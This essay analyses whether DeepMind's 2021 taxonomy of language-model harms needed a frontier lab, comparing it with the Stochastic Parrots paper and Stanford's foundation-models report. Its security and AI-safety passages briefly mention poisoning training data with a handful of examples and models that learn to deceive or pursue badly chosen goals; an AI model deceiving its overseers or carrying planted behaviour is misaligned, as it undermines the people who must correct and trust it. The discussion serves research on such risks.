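# Did DeepMind's 2021 taxonomy of language-model harms need a frontier lab behind it?

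## The documents, the model and the question

On 8 December 2021 DeepMind, a London research company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, released three papers on language models, the kind of system that now runs chatbots. One described Gopher, a new model with 280 billion parameters. Another, *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021), set out the DeepMind taxonomy, a list of 21 risks in six groups.

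Two earlier documents of 2021 had already covered much of this ground. In March, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) criticised the race towards ever larger language models. In August, Rishi Bommasani and more than a hundred co-authors published *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, Stanford University's survey of large general-purpose models. The DeepMind taxonomy was the only one of the three that a frontier lab issued under its own name. A frontier lab trains models that are among the most capable of their time, as DeepMind, OpenAI and Google did in 2021. Whether the taxonomy needed such a lab depends on what the lab contributed and on what other people would have written without it.

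### Language models and Gopher

A language model learns from a body of text how likely each word is to come next. Sánchez García and Gasser, in *Stochastic Parrots*, illustrate this with the English Bible. After the words "the beginning of", the most frequent next words are "creation", "reign" and "world", and a short program can count such cases. To write something new, the program might start with "In the", which is followed by 75 different words in the Bible, most often "day". Always choosing the most common word would produce the same text every time, so the program picks the next word at random and gives frequent words a better chance, like a loaded die with 75 sides. If the die lands on "beginning", the program looks up what can follow "In the beginning" and rolls again.

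In symbols, the model treats the probability of a text as a product of next-word probabilities:

p("In the beginning") = p("In") × p("the" | "In") × p("beginning" | "In the")

The bar means "given". Modern models replace the counting with a neural network. Training adjusts the network's numbers, called parameters, until the network gives high probability to the training text. This procedure does not reward a true sentence over a common false one, or a fair description over a slur. Weidinger and colleagues trace several of the risks they list to this, because a model that mirrors its training text well will also mirror its stereotypes and errors.

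Gopher was a very large model of this kind. Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues (2021) trained six models for *Scaling Language Models*, ranging from 44 million to 280 billion parameters, and named the largest Gopher. OpenAI's GPT-3, the best-known model of the previous year, had 175 billion. Each of the six learned from 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), which the researchers drew from a collection of about 10.5 terabytes of web pages, books, news and code. They trained Gopher on 4,096 of Google's specialised chips. It beat earlier language models on most of the tests where a comparison was possible. Outsiders could not try it. In the model card, a standard form that describes a model and its proper uses, the researchers named "DeepMind researchers" as the intended users and added, "We will not make this model available publicly."

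### What the taxonomy is for

A taxonomy of harms sorts the ways a technology could hurt people, so that those who build, study or regulate it can consider them one at a time and notice which ones share a cause. Weidinger and colleagues wanted theirs to inform decisions at organisations that work on language models, contribute to public discussion, and guide research on remedies. They also covered many risks in one place because a remedy for one harm can worsen another. For example, researchers had found that methods for making models less toxic could bias them against marginalised groups, a problem that someone looking only at toxicity would miss.

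The six risk areas, with the number of risks in each, are:

- Discrimination, exclusion and toxicity (4): the model produces discriminatory, exclusionary or abusive language, or works worse for some groups.
- Information hazards (3): it leaks or correctly infers private or sensitive information.
- Misinformation harms (3): it gives people false or misleading information.
- Malicious uses (4): people use it to do harm on purpose, for example in fraud or disinformation.
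- Human-computer interaction harms (3): users trust a conversational agent, a system that talks with them in dialogue, too much or treat it as human.
- Automation, access and environmental harms (4): running the models uses energy, their use may worsen jobs, and the benefits reach people unequally.

The taxonomy also labels each risk "observed" or "anticipated". Observed risks, such as social stereotypes, have already been documented. The likelihood of anticipated risks still needs study, as with the worry that machine-written songs and stories could undercut the people who write them for a living. An author can argue for an anticipated risk without a model, but needs evidence from some system, though not necessarily their own, to list a risk as observed.

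Weidinger and colleagues wrote that several of the risks on their list were neither new nor specific to language models. They said they had collected candidates from academic fields, civil society organisations and news reports, then added more from their own "experience and expertise". Any new risks the lab contributed should be among those additions.

### The order of events

The dates limit who could have learned what from whom.

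- October 2020: four authors submit the Parrots paper to a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency, according to Sánchez García and Gasser.
- Autumn 2020: work on the DeepMind taxonomy begins, by the account of Weidinger and colleagues.
- November and December 2020: DeepMind trains Gopher, as Rae and colleagues report in the Gopher paper.
- 10 March 2021: the conference hears the Parrots paper, on the date that UW News' *Large computer language models carry environmental, social risks* (2021) gives.
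- Summer 2021: Weidinger and colleagues complete the taxonomy, again by their own account.
- August 2021: the Stanford report appears.
- 8 December 2021: DeepMind announces the taxonomy and Gopher together.

The final text cannot date from the summer. Weidinger and colleagues cite at least four papers that first appeared in September 2021, including the one that introduced TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common human falsehoods. September could count as summer, but the bibliography also includes a blog post dated October 2021 and the Gopher paper itself. The authors most likely settled the structure and most of the analysis by the summer and kept adding references through the autumn.

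When DeepMind began work on its taxonomy, the Parrots paper had at most just been submitted. By the time DeepMind finished, that paper had been out for months and the Stanford report had also appeared. The taxonomy cites both in its introduction. If a risk appears in all three documents, DeepMind may have taken it from the earlier two, so the overlap isn't evidence that DeepMind identified the risk independently.

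The risk work almost certainly began before Gopher was finished. Gopher's model card is dated December 2020, and Rae and colleagues report in the Gopher paper that training took 920 hours, a little over 38 days, in November and December. A run of that length that ended by 31 December must have started by about 23 November. It is unlikely to have started before November, because the team collected its web data that month. If "autumn" means September to November, the risk work probably began before training did, though both could also have started in late November.

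At first, therefore, nobody could have based the list on Gopher's outputs. But Gopher may still have influenced it. The team spent several months of 2020 gathering the training data, so DeepMind was already preparing a large model when the risk work started, and that plan may have prompted the work. The authors could also have used the finished model, since at least half a year passed between the end of training and the completion of their analysis.

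Eleven of the taxonomy's 23 authors also wrote the Gopher paper, and Laura Weidinger, who led the taxonomy, worked on Gopher's model and data cards. She and two of the Gopher authors signed the joint announcement, *Language modelling at scale* (Rae, Irving and Weidinger, 2021). It presented the taxonomy to the public as the second of three papers, after Gopher and before one on RETRO, a model that looks up passages of text while it makes its predictions. They credited the Parrots paper and the Stanford report as prior research.

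### Four things a lab could supply

Model access is the most obvious of these. It has three levels: reading a model's published outputs, querying the model, and working with its weights (the trained parameters) and training data. Weidinger and colleagues observed that only a few research groups and developers had access to raw language models, and that few people could therefore assess the risks early. Only DeepMind's own staff had such access to Gopher. But researchers can learn a good deal by querying a model. For their entry on stereotypes, Weidinger and colleagues relied partly on Abubakar Abid and colleagues, who tested GPT-3 without working at OpenAI. In 23% of those test cases, the model completed an analogy about "Muslim" with "terrorist".

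A lab can also pay people from many disciplines to work on one document for most of a year. The taxonomy's 23 authors all listed DeepMind as an affiliation, and three also listed a university. In the announcement, Rae and colleagues name the company's language, deep learning, ethics and safety teams as sources of expertise. This was a real resource but hardly a rare one, as the Stanford report's long author list shows.

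Control over decisions is different because it concerns what happens after the writing. A model's owner decides what goes into the training data, who may use the model and whether to release it. Rae and colleagues accepted some responsibility for ensuring that remedies were in place wherever anyone deployed Gopher, and said they would act on it partly "by influencing those deployments". They had already chosen not to filter toxic text out of the training data, reasoning that filtering can introduce new biases. A critic outside the company could only have advised them on that choice.

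DeepMind's name can also give a document authority, the weight readers grant it because of who issued it, and reach, the number of people who read and use it. Kahn (2021) covered Gopher in *Fortune* on the day of DeepMind's release, and five days later Tech Brew's *DeepMind releases trio of papers on large language models* (2021) described all three papers, including the taxonomy's six areas. The taxonomy would probably have had less press if a small university department had released it alone.

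The Parrots paper complicates the point about names. Emily Bender's web page *Stochastic Parrots* lists press stories about it from 3 and 4 December 2020, three months before the conference. Journalists covered it because Timnit Gebru, one of its authors and a head of Google's ethics team, had just lost her job there; according to Sánchez García and Gasser, she had refused to take her name off the paper. Google's name drew readers to this paper too, although the company did not want to be associated with it. The paper is also a poor example of work done without a lab, since two of its four authors were on Google's staff when they submitted it.

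### Three strengths of "needed"

The claim that the taxonomy needed a lab is a claim about what people would have written, known or done if DeepMind had not produced it. The strongest version is that a given result would have been impossible without the lab. A weaker version is that it would have come later. If it would have come at about the same time and in much the same form, the lab was not needed for it.

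The middle possibility should be taken seriously. Margaret Mitchell, an author of the Parrots paper, told a reporter that she and her co-authors had hurried because they could see that the technology was about to take off that year and wanted the problems discussed then (Tech Brew, *How Google's 2021 AI ethics debate foreshadowed the future*, 2023). If she was right about the timing, the same warning could be much less useful a year later.

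An invented case shows how the documents, the model and the question can be separated. A company has trained a model on text it has not released. Its staff publish a warning that when parents ask how much fever medicine to give a child, the model tends to answer with the adult dose.

Suppose first that the warning includes a cause. The staff found badly scanned medicine leaflets in the training data, in which the column for children had slipped out of place. They removed the leaflets and retrained the model, and the error went away. Nobody without the data and the means to retrain the model could have shown this, so this finding needed the lab.

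Now suppose that the warning reports only the wrong answers. Any pharmacist with a login could find those in an afternoon, but the company doesn't open the model to the public until a year after its staff publish the warning. The staff can therefore report the errors a year before an outside pharmacist could. How much that helps depends on what happens during the year. It may help a great deal if other companies are selling similar models to clinics.

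Finally, suppose that a pharmacist with no access to the model had published a paper in March, reasoning from how language models work and how leaflets are written that such systems would mix up doses. In December the company's staff gave the same warning and cited her. The warning would have existed without their document, so the lab was not needed for the knowledge. It may still have been needed for reach, if hospital managers who had never heard of the pharmacist read the company's version.

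In all three cases, only the company can remove the leaflets or hold the model back, so the remedy needed the lab on the strongest reading of "needed". This doesn't show that the warning did, because the company could act on the pharmacist's paper just as well as on its own.

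## What the Stochastic Parrots paper had already covered

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" drew on published research to answer the question in its subtitle, "Can Language Models Be Too Big?" Bender and colleagues built no model and tested none. They argued that as models and their training data grow, costs rise, the data become harder to inspect, and readers more easily mistake the output for something a person meant.

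### Who pays for larger models

Bender and colleagues began with energy, taking most of their figures from a 2019 study by Emma Strubell and colleagues. That study estimated that one training procedure emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, about as much as an average person emits in 57 years. The procedure included neural architecture search, in which a program tries out many designs for a model, so the figure covers more than a single training run. Training BERT, a much-used Google model, once was estimated to take about as much energy as one flight across the United States. Bender and colleagues gave no energy figure for GPT-3 or anything larger. They were concerned about such models because the computing power used in the largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold in six years. They also noted that running a popular model might eventually use more energy than training it, a problem the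 DeepMind taxonomy later took up.

Computing costs limit who can take part. Strubell and colleagues estimated that architecture search added about $150,000 in computing costs for each gain of 0.1 points on BLEU, a standard score for translation quality. Few research groups can pay that much, and those groups work mostly on English and a handful of other languages.

People who gain little from the technology may still be harmed by its effect on the climate. Bender and colleagues pointed to the Maldives, which rising seas may cover by 2100, and to Sudan, where floods had recently affected 800,000 people. Nobody was training comparable models for Dhivehi or Sudanese Arabic. These examples are fair evidence that the benefits and the climate damage fall on different people, but the paper doesn't estimate how much of the damage comes from language models.

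### Why more text does not mean more points of view

Bender and colleagues argued that even a dataset drawn from the whole web overrepresents some people's opinions. Young people and people in rich countries are more likely to be online, and some people who are online write much more than others on the sites that developers use. OpenAI gathered the training text for GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, by following links from Reddit. A 2016 survey found that 67% of Reddit's users in the United States were men and 64% were between 18 and 29. In surveys of Wikipedia's contributors, women and girls made up 8.8 to 15%.

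Harassment narrows the range further. One researcher documented cases in which Twitter suspended people who had received death threats and left the senders' accounts open. Web crawlers then tend to miss sites with few links, such as the blogs on which some older people write about ageism. Finally, developers filter the collected pages. For one large dataset, they removed every page containing any of about 400 "bad" words, most of them related to sex. This removes pornography, but also pages on which gay and transgender people write about their own lives.

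The paper cites a source for each of these steps, but not for the size of their combined effect. Bender and colleagues claimed that white supremacist and misogynistic views are more common in the training data than in the population. But their figures describe who uses certain websites, and nobody had counted the views in a dataset. They acknowledged a similar gap for GPT-3. OpenAI had kept web pages that resembled those Reddit users linked to, and Bender and colleagues wrote that what else this filter removed was "unmeasured (and thus unknown)". A lab's data would have helped here, because someone at OpenAI could have compared the text before and after filtering.

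Even a well-balanced dataset goes out of date, because social movements change how people talk about a subject and a model trained on earlier text keeps the earlier wording. Bender and colleagues called this "value-lock". Their main evidence is a study of Wikipedia by Marlon Twyman and colleagues. As the Black Lives Matter movement grew, editors covered more shootings of Black people, wrote the articles sooner, and created or updated articles about earlier deaths. A model trained before then would have missed all of this, and retraining is so expensive that even large companies probably couldn't do it often enough to keep up. The study shows that the written record changes. Bender and colleagues also argue that a model's outdated language holds a movement back, but they don't test this.

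Large datasets are also hard to document. A developer who collects text without recording where it came from will eventually have too much to document afterwards, a problem Bender and colleagues called "documentation debt". Nobody can then trace a harmful output to its source. Bender and colleagues recommended budgeting for documentation at the start and collecting only as much text as that budget covers. Their slides for a September 2021 talk put this rule directly under the question "How big is too big?", and it is the closest they came to a numerical limit.

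### What researchers had already found in the models

By the time the paper came out, many researchers had found prejudice in language models. Ben Hutchinson and colleagues reported that BERT linked phrases about disabled people with more negative words. Other researchers found that BERT, GPT-2 and two other models were more biased against people in several marginalised groups than you would expect from the bias against each group. Gehman and colleagues got toxic sentences from models like GPT-3 using harmless prompts. They also found 272,000 documents from unreliable news sites in GPT-2's training data, and 63,000 from forums that Reddit had banned.

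Bender and colleagues valued such tests but did not think that passing them proved a model safe. The programs that score text for toxicity are themselves flawed. One widely used program rated sentences as more toxic when they mentioned a marginalised group. Testers also have to know in advance which groups to test for, and most researchers started from the categories in American law, such as race and gender, so their tests could miss prejudice about caste, for example. A lab has the same problem as anyone else, since it can have full access to a model and still not know what to look for.

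### Text that nobody meant

Good test scores can also mislead researchers about what a model has learned. Bender and colleagues cited experiments in which models did well on tests of language understanding by picking up accidental cues in the questions. They worried that researchers were spending their time on such scores. In a sample of papers from three leading conferences since 2018, they found that about 26% cited the original BERT paper. This is one of the few statistics in the Stochastic Parrots paper that they produced themselves.

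Bender and colleagues also had a theoretical reason to doubt that the models understood anything. When people talk, each forms an idea of what the other knows and intends, and readers do the same with a stranger's writing. A language model learns only from the forms of words, and is trained without a listener or any thought to share. They therefore called it a "stochastic parrot", a system that strings together words by probability "without any reference to meaning", leaving the reader to supply the meaning. As an example, they reprinted text about a Russian mercenary group that Kris McGuffie and Alex Newhouse had obtained from GPT-3. The text gives the group's leader a detailed career, with dates, postings and a seat in parliament, and reads as if someone had looked it up.

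Most of the harms in the paper don't depend on whether language models understand anything, which researchers still dispute. A reader who believes a false biography is misled even if the system has some grasp of what a mercenary is, because the text looks like a claim and nobody has taken responsibility for it. Bender and colleagues made this point about accountability, and it is easier to defend than their claim about meaning.

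### The harms that follow

Most of the harms come from fluent text that carries the prejudice a model has absorbed. A model repeats a stereotype, and people pass the text on. Readers who belong to the stereotyped group may suffer psychological harm, while others may find their prejudice confirmed and act on it. If the text ends up in the next model's training data, the cycle repeats. Bender and colleagues cited the findings on toxic output as evidence that models repeat stereotypes, and psychological research on small, repeated slights as evidence of the effects on readers.

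Prejudice in a language model can also do damage where nobody reads the output. Developers may build the model into a system that classifies documents or expands search queries, and the system can then treat some groups worse without the operator or the people concerned knowing why. For search, "Stochastic Parrots" relies on Safiya Noble's book, which documented how search results can reinforce negative stereotypes.

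Some people will misuse a model on purpose. McGuffie and Newhouse showed that GPT-3 could write in the voice of a conspiracy theorist. An extremist group could fill a message board with such posts, so that a newcomer would seem to be among many like-minded people. The experiment showed that the posts are easy to produce, but it did not test whether they would recruit anyone.

The most concrete case is a translation error. A Palestinian man wrote "good morning" in Arabic on Facebook, the site's software translated it into Hebrew as "attack them", and Israeli police arrested him. The police mistook the software's error for the man's own words, which is the confusion the paper describes. But the arrest happened in 2017, before any of the models on the paper's list, and the error was in a very short phrase. Bender and colleagues suggested that larger models would make such mistakes harder to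 notice, because a long, fluent passage gives fewer signs of an error. That is plausible, but this case can't confirm it.

The Stochastic Parrots paper's evidence on privacy bears more directly on model size. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered personal information from a language model by prompting it to repeat its training data, and they could extract more from larger models. Even if the information was already somewhere on the web, a model gives people another way to find it, and this harm does not require anyone to misread the output.

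### What the authors recommended

Most of Bender and colleagues' advice applies before anyone starts to build. They wanted researchers to weigh the environmental impact and financial cost first, then choose and document their data with care. They recommended pre-mortems, in which a team imagines that its project has failed and works out what might have gone wrong. They also recommended value-sensitive design, in which developers identify everyone a technology will affect, including people who never use it, and ask them what they value. They argued that these methods work best early, because people already committed to a project are less willing to change course.

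"Stochastic Parrots" addressed the objection that stopping the growth of language models might disadvantage deaf people who use automatic captions, since larger models had improved speech recognition. Bender and colleagues replied that the largest models were usually too slow for live captions and that there were other ways to improve speech recognition. They also suggested that, if large models did prove necessary, developers might mark the models' text with a hidden signal so that others could detect it. They were firmer about systems that convincingly imitate people, which they thought carried a "risk of extreme harms".

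### What the authors had to work with

The paper's table of recent models has twelve entries. Six have between 66 million and 355 million parameters: BERT, DistilBERT, ALBERT, XLNet, ERNIE-Gen and RoBERTa. The others are MegatronLM (8.3 billion), T5-11B (11 billion), T-NLG (17 billion), GPT-3 (175 billion), GShard (600 billion) and Switch-C (1.57 trillion). GPT-2 and an earlier system, ELMo, also appear in the discussion of bias. Gopher is absent because DeepMind had not yet announced it.

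No finding in the paper depends on privileged access to any of these. Bender told UW News that the answers came from "surveying literature across a broad range of fields and pulling them together". Bender and colleagues noted that GPT-3's training data were not openly available, and they left the size of GShard's dataset blank in their table, although GShard was a Google model and several of them worked at Google. Some of the researchers they cited did need a form of access, such as McGuffie and Newhouse, who needed to query GPT-3.

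The Stochastic Parrots paper also relied on what the labs had published. It could criticise the filter for GPT-3's training data because OpenAI had described that filter, and it noted that OpenAI's own model card already mentioned the bias towards young users and developed countries. If the companies had kept these details to themselves, much of the argument about data would have been guesswork. So the paper shows that people could identify these risks without access to a lab's models, provided that the labs disclosed about as much as these companies had.

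### Five of the seven authors worked at Google

The published paper lists four authors, including Margaret Mitchell under the pseudonym "Shmargaret Shmitchell", of "The Aether". In the acknowledgements, Bender and colleagues state that seven people did the work and that their employer required some of them to remove their names. In slides for a later talk, Bender (2022) credited Mitchell and three other collaborators, Vinodkumar Prabhakaran, Mark Díaz and Ben Hutchinson. VentureBeat had identified all four as Google researchers when it reported on the draft. The project began as an exchange of messages between Bender and Timnit Gebru, who was then also at Google. Of the seven, only Bender and her doctoral student Angelina McMillan-Major were from a university.

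Stochastic Parrots is even less the work of outsiders than its four published names suggest, and it draws on the expertise of Google's staff. The study of BERT and disability was Hutchinson's, and Prabhakaran, Hutchinson and Mitchell had written one of the papers on faults in toxicity scoring. But the argument about meaning came from earlier work by Bender and Alexander Koller. The comparison with DeepMind is good evidence that the paper's argument did not need inside access to a model, but it can't show that researchers with no connection to a frontier lab would have written the same paper in 2020, because most of the people who wrote it worked for one.

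Bender and colleagues thank Iason Gabriel and William Isaac, who later co-wrote DeepMind's taxonomy, for comments and discussion while the Stochastic Parrots paper was being drafted and revised. MIT Technology Review (2020) also described the draft on 4 December 2020, during the dispute over Gebru's departure from Google. DeepMind's team could therefore have known the paper's main argument when their own work had only just begun.

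### An argument about size, with gaps on misuse

Bender and colleagues present each risk as a reason to question the race to build larger language models. They do not try to list every risk. They mention "a third category of risk" at one point, but they never number the risks or sort them by how well researchers have documented them. The paper is therefore more pointed than a taxonomy, but harder for a developer to use when checking a planned product against known dangers.

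"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" covers deliberate misuse only briefly. Besides extremist recruitment, it mentions machine-written term papers, social media bots, the extraction of personal data and searches for "dangerous knowledge" such as tax avoidance advice. It does not discuss fraud, malicious code or government surveillance, all of which Weidinger and colleagues include.

### How often the taxonomy cites it

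Weidinger and colleagues cite the Parrots paper eleven times in the body of the taxonomy:

| Place in the taxonomy | Citations | What the citation supports |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction, limitations and history of language models | 3 | Earlier work on risks, the environmental cost of training, the growth of models |
| Exclusionary norms, including the overview of the risk area | 5 | Models carry the values of their training text, exclude people who don't fit, and may lock old norms in |
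| Lower performance for some languages and groups | 1 | Unequal benefits can deepen existing inequality |
| Environmental harms | 1 | Training a model has an environmental cost |
| Unequal access to benefits | 1 | Justice in the global distribution of benefits and risks |

DeepMind's taxonomy cites the Stochastic Parrots paper on only four of its 21 risks, and nearly half of those citations concern exclusionary norms. On that risk, Weidinger and colleagues quote an example from the paper, the phrase "women doctors", which suggests that a doctor is normally a man.

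An appendix that lists the evidence for each risk cites the Parrots paper twice more, for environmental harms and for unequal access. The paper is the appendix's only source on unequal access. Weidinger and colleagues label this risk "observed", but the Parrots paper supports it mostly with an argument and examples, such as the missing models for Dhivehi. A lab with a model and a budget could have measured how much worse its system served speakers of such languages.

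The count understates how much the two documents share, because Weidinger and colleagues often cite the underlying research directly. Under information hazards, they cite Carlini and colleagues on leaked training data but not the Parrots paper. Under malicious uses, they cite McGuffie and Newhouse on extremist text. Under misinformation, they cite Bender and Koller three times, partly for the point that a model trained only on text has no link to the world outside it. They do not cite the Parrots paper in the risk area on human-computer interaction, although "Stochastic Parrots" had argued at length that people treat fluent text as if somebody meant it.

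## What Stanford's foundation models report had already covered

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021), written by a much larger group, filled many of the Parrots paper's gaps five months later. The group coined the term "foundation model" for a model that learns from broad data and that people can adapt to many tasks. GPT-3 is one, and so is CLIP, an OpenAI model that learned from pairs of images and text.

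The project began in March 2021 as an informal group of Stanford students, faculty and researchers. In August the university's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) launched a Center for Research on Foundation Models. The group's report ran to 200 pages, according to Stanford HAI's launch announcement, *Introducing the Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM)* (2021). Six of its 26 chapters deal with society, and the chapters on security and AI safety also analyse risks. A small team wrote each chapter. Like the Parrots paper, the report mostly surveys existing research.

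### One model under many products

The Stanford report's account of risk centres on homogenisation, the building of many products on the same few models. A defect in one model can reach all the products built on it. By 2021 almost all the best language systems were adaptations of a handful of models such as BERT, which Google used in its search engine. Reuse also means that one repair to the shared model can improve every product. Rishi Bommasani and Percy Liang, the centre's director, called this consolidation "a double-edged sword" in Stanford HAI's *Reflections on Foundation Models* (2021).

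An invented case shows why shared defects matter. Five employers screen job applications with software, and each program wrongly rejects one suitable applicant in ten. If the programs make their errors independently, the chance that all five reject the same suitable applicant is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.00001

or one in 100,000. If all five employers use the same model and it makes the same errors everywhere, the chance is one in ten. The total number of wrong rejections is the same on average, so a test of any single program would not reveal the difference. But in the second case all the errors fall on the same people, and none of the five employers will hire them.

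Real cases lie in between, since each employer may adapt the model with its own data and remove some of the shared errors. In 2021 there was little evidence on how many errors survive. Bommasani and colleagues noted that image models trained on ImageNet, a standard dataset, often recognise a cow by the green grass behind it. They wrote that researchers still needed to find out how far similar training data would make adapted systems fail in the same way. In May 2026 Bommasani, Liang and three colleagues presented a study of hiring algorithms. Stanford HAI called it the first large one "in the wild" and warned of "systemic rejection" in its headline.

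Homogenisation is not one of the DeepMind taxonomy's 21 risks. The taxonomy sorts risks by kind of harm, whereas homogenisation determines how widely a harm spreads and whether the same people suffer it repeatedly.

### What the chapters on society claim

The chapter on inequity and fairness separates a model's intrinsic biases, such as a stereotype it has learned, from the extrinsic harms that people suffer when someone uses a product built on it. For example, researchers had already measured that speech recognition worked less well for speakers of African American English, and the chapter predicts that those speakers would be at a disadvantage if employers used it in job interviews or courts used it to transcribe hearings. Bommasani and colleagues also note that someone harmed by a product had no established way to reach the company that trained the underlying model, and that nobody had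 settled which of the two companies was responsible.

On misuse, the Stanford report goes well beyond the Parrots paper. Bommasani and colleagues expected foundation models to make harmful content better, cheaper and easier to tailor to its target. They reported that one Russian influence operation against Americans in 2017 had a budget of $12.2 million, and that a later campaign paid American freelancers $75 to $200 per article. With a model, a few editors could correct machine-written drafts instead, but the misuse chapter has no matching figure for what that would cost. The evidence on tailoring also comes from work people did by hand. Russian posts in 2016 argued that the United States should leave Syria, in one version for Black Lives Matter activists and in another for Texas secessionists. Bommasani and colleagues predicted that models would do this at scale.

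The misuse chapter also covers fake images and video, including the case of Rana Ayyub, an Indian journalist who left public life for months after someone put her face into a pornographic film. Weidinger and colleagues exclude models that combine language with vision or robotics, and refer readers to the Stanford report for those risks.

For the environment, Bommasani and colleagues propose a cost-benefit formula for deciding whether to use a model M:

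V(M) = S(M) − C(M) − E(M) − O(M)

V is the model's overall value and S is its net social benefit. C is the social cost of the carbon it emits, E is the cost of its energy, and O covers other environmental damage, such as pollution from chip factories. For C, Bommasani and colleagues cite an official American upper estimate of $105 per tonne of carbon dioxide. At that price, the 284 tonnes from the training procedure in the Parrots paper would cost society about $30,000. This figure depends heavily on the carbon price, which they describe as contentious.

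The Stanford researchers also qualify the Parrots paper's argument about the environmental impact of training. Using published estimates for BERT, they calculate that training it once and adapting it to each task takes less energy than training a separate model for every task, if people use it for at least about 80 tasks. Emissions also depend on where the computers are, because Québec runs largely on hydroelectric power and Estonia on shale oil. DeepMind's taxonomy mentions the environmental impact of training only briefly, since Weidinger and colleagues covered only the risks of operating a model.

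The legal chapter covers only the United States and relies on statutes, court cases and legal scholarship. It discusses whether developers may train on copies of copyrighted text, who is liable when a model's prediction injures someone, whether the constitutional right to free speech covers a model's output, and who owns that output. According to the chapter, the courts have not decided most of these questions. The taxonomy has no risk area for law.

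The economics chapter relies mainly on a database of American occupations. Writing is part of a primary task in about 13% of them, and these occupations pay over $675 billion a year in wages. These figures indicate how much work the models could affect, but not how many jobs they would remove. Bommasani and colleagues expected wages to fall where models replace workers and possibly to rise where models help them or create new tasks. They also worried that a few companies would own the models and collect most of the gains. DeepMind's taxonomy includes inequality, job quality and creative work, but deliberately leaves out the benefits of language models. The Stanford chapter discusses both harms and benefits, and mentions a program that cut the typing needed to enter clinical terms by 67%.

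The chapter on the ethics of scale contains the least measurement and the most direct advice. It covers homogenisation, the power of companies that own models, and the incentive to collect ever more data. It illustrates the last with Clearview AI, which took photographs from social media without consent and sold face recognition to the police. Bommasani and colleagues also asked when developers should refuse to build a model at all. They rejected the usual argument that someone else would build it anyway, and probably do it worse, because people are responsible for what they build and one company's decision to go ahead pressures its competitors to follow.

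They reasoned that a government planning large-scale disinformation could probably build its own model, so releasing a finished one would mainly help people with fewer resources, who might use it for spam, fake reviews or cheating in exams. They judged that the benefits of wider testing and use outweighed this harm. The argument is weaker if a capable group would need years to build a comparable model, because release would save it that time.

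### Attacks and large accidents

The Stanford report's security chapter applies the idea of homogenisation to deliberate attacks. If an attacker poisons a model's training data by adding malicious examples, every product built on the model may inherit the damage. Nicholas Carlini and Andreas Terzis had found that a targeted attack on a model like CLIP required changing as few as two of its three million training examples. Models that handle both images and text can also fail in new ways. For example, CLIP classified an apple as an iPod when someone stuck a label reading "iPod" on it. None of the taxonomy's 21 entries is about data poisoning.

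The AI safety chapter considers catastrophes, though Bommasani and colleagues acknowledged that the models of 2021 might be far from causing one. In one of their scenarios, homogenisation leads several critical systems, or a system and its backup, to use the same model, so one unfamiliar situation could make them all fail together. They also discussed models that learn to deceive or that pursue a badly chosen goal. Weidinger and colleagues left out risks they expected to depend on capabilities several years away, and pointed to other literature for some of them.

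### What universities could not do

Companies had built nearly all foundation models, and most academics could not afford to train one. Bommasani and colleagues cited an outside estimate that training GPT-3 cost over $4.6 million and that research and development cost between $11.4 million and $27.6 million. Tech Brew (2021) gave a higher reported figure of $12 million for training.

Academics could still study smaller models, or large ones that companies had released, such as BERT. Bommasani and colleagues thought this was useful but insufficient. One limitation is that some abilities appear only in large models. GPT-3 could pick up a new task from instructions in its prompt, while the smaller GPT-2 could barely do this. Another is that a researcher who finds a bias in a released model may not be able to work out how to train a model without it, because that takes repeated experiments at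 full scale. This second limitation affects fixing harms more than finding them, so it gives a lab less of an advantage in writing a taxonomy than in acting on one.

"On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models" argued that universities should help shape the technology because they bring together many disciplines and have different incentives from companies. Companies have little reason to develop products for people who cannot pay; drug companies, for example, invest little in malaria treatments. The point about incentives is stronger, since DeepMind also assembled a team from varied disciplines for its taxonomy.

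Their proposed remedies were:

- Public computing: governments would pay for shared machines, as they paid for the Hubble telescope and the Large Hadron Collider. An American plan for a National Research Cloud was a first step.
- Volunteer computing: people would lend spare capacity on their own computers, as they already did to simulate proteins. Slow connections between the machines made this hard for training large models.
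- Access for auditors: companies would let outsiders query a model, inspect its training data and calculate how small changes to an input affect the output. A neutral board would choose who got early access, so that auditors need not fear losing it if they published bad news.

Meredith Whittaker, a co-founder of the AI Now Institute, objected that wider access to computing could also increase "the power of the few companies that gatekeep these resources", as Tech Brew reported. Her objection is stronger if a public cloud rents its machines from those companies than if the government owns them.

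Bommasani and colleagues described the gap in computing power but did not measure its effect on research. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) later showed that, as this gap opened up, purely academic teams made up a smaller share of the teams working on computing-heavy topics, especially foundation models. This is a correlation, but it fits the Stanford argument. The study recommended much the same remedies as the Stanford report, including public computing and outside audits.

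### Which risk chapters the gap affected

A lab's model would have added little to the chapters on law and economics, because their evidence came from court records and employment data. Published studies supplied the information needed for the misuse chapter about what past campaigns had cost and what GPT-3 could write.

The effect on the fairness chapter was greater. Bommasani and colleagues wrote that the relationship between a model's training data and its biases was still unclear. To establish it, a researcher would have to change the data, retrain the model and compare the results. They hoped experiments on small models would reveal patterns that also hold for large ones, so that a university could afford part of this work. Nobody can complete the environmental cost-benefit formula for a model unless its developer reports its energy use, which the developer could do without giving anyone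 access to the model.

So the gap affected some risk chapters as well as the technical ones, mainly in explaining what caused a harm or calculating its size. Full access to a model would not have closed the whole gap. Bommasani and colleagues also wanted studies of people using specific products, and companies kept most information about those products private. A lab could not have supplied such studies from an unreleased model either, and Gopher had no outside users.

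### Access to GPT-3 and ties to industry

OpenAI had not released GPT-3, but it let what Bommasani and colleagues called "a limited pool of people" use the model through its servers. That pool included some Stanford researchers, among them Abubakar Abid and James Zou, who worked on the tests of bias against Muslims that DeepMind's taxonomy later cited. Tech Brew reported that when they had GPT-3 complete sentences about Muslims, it produced violent language in more than 60% of cases. The Stanford report also cites their study as evidence of bias.

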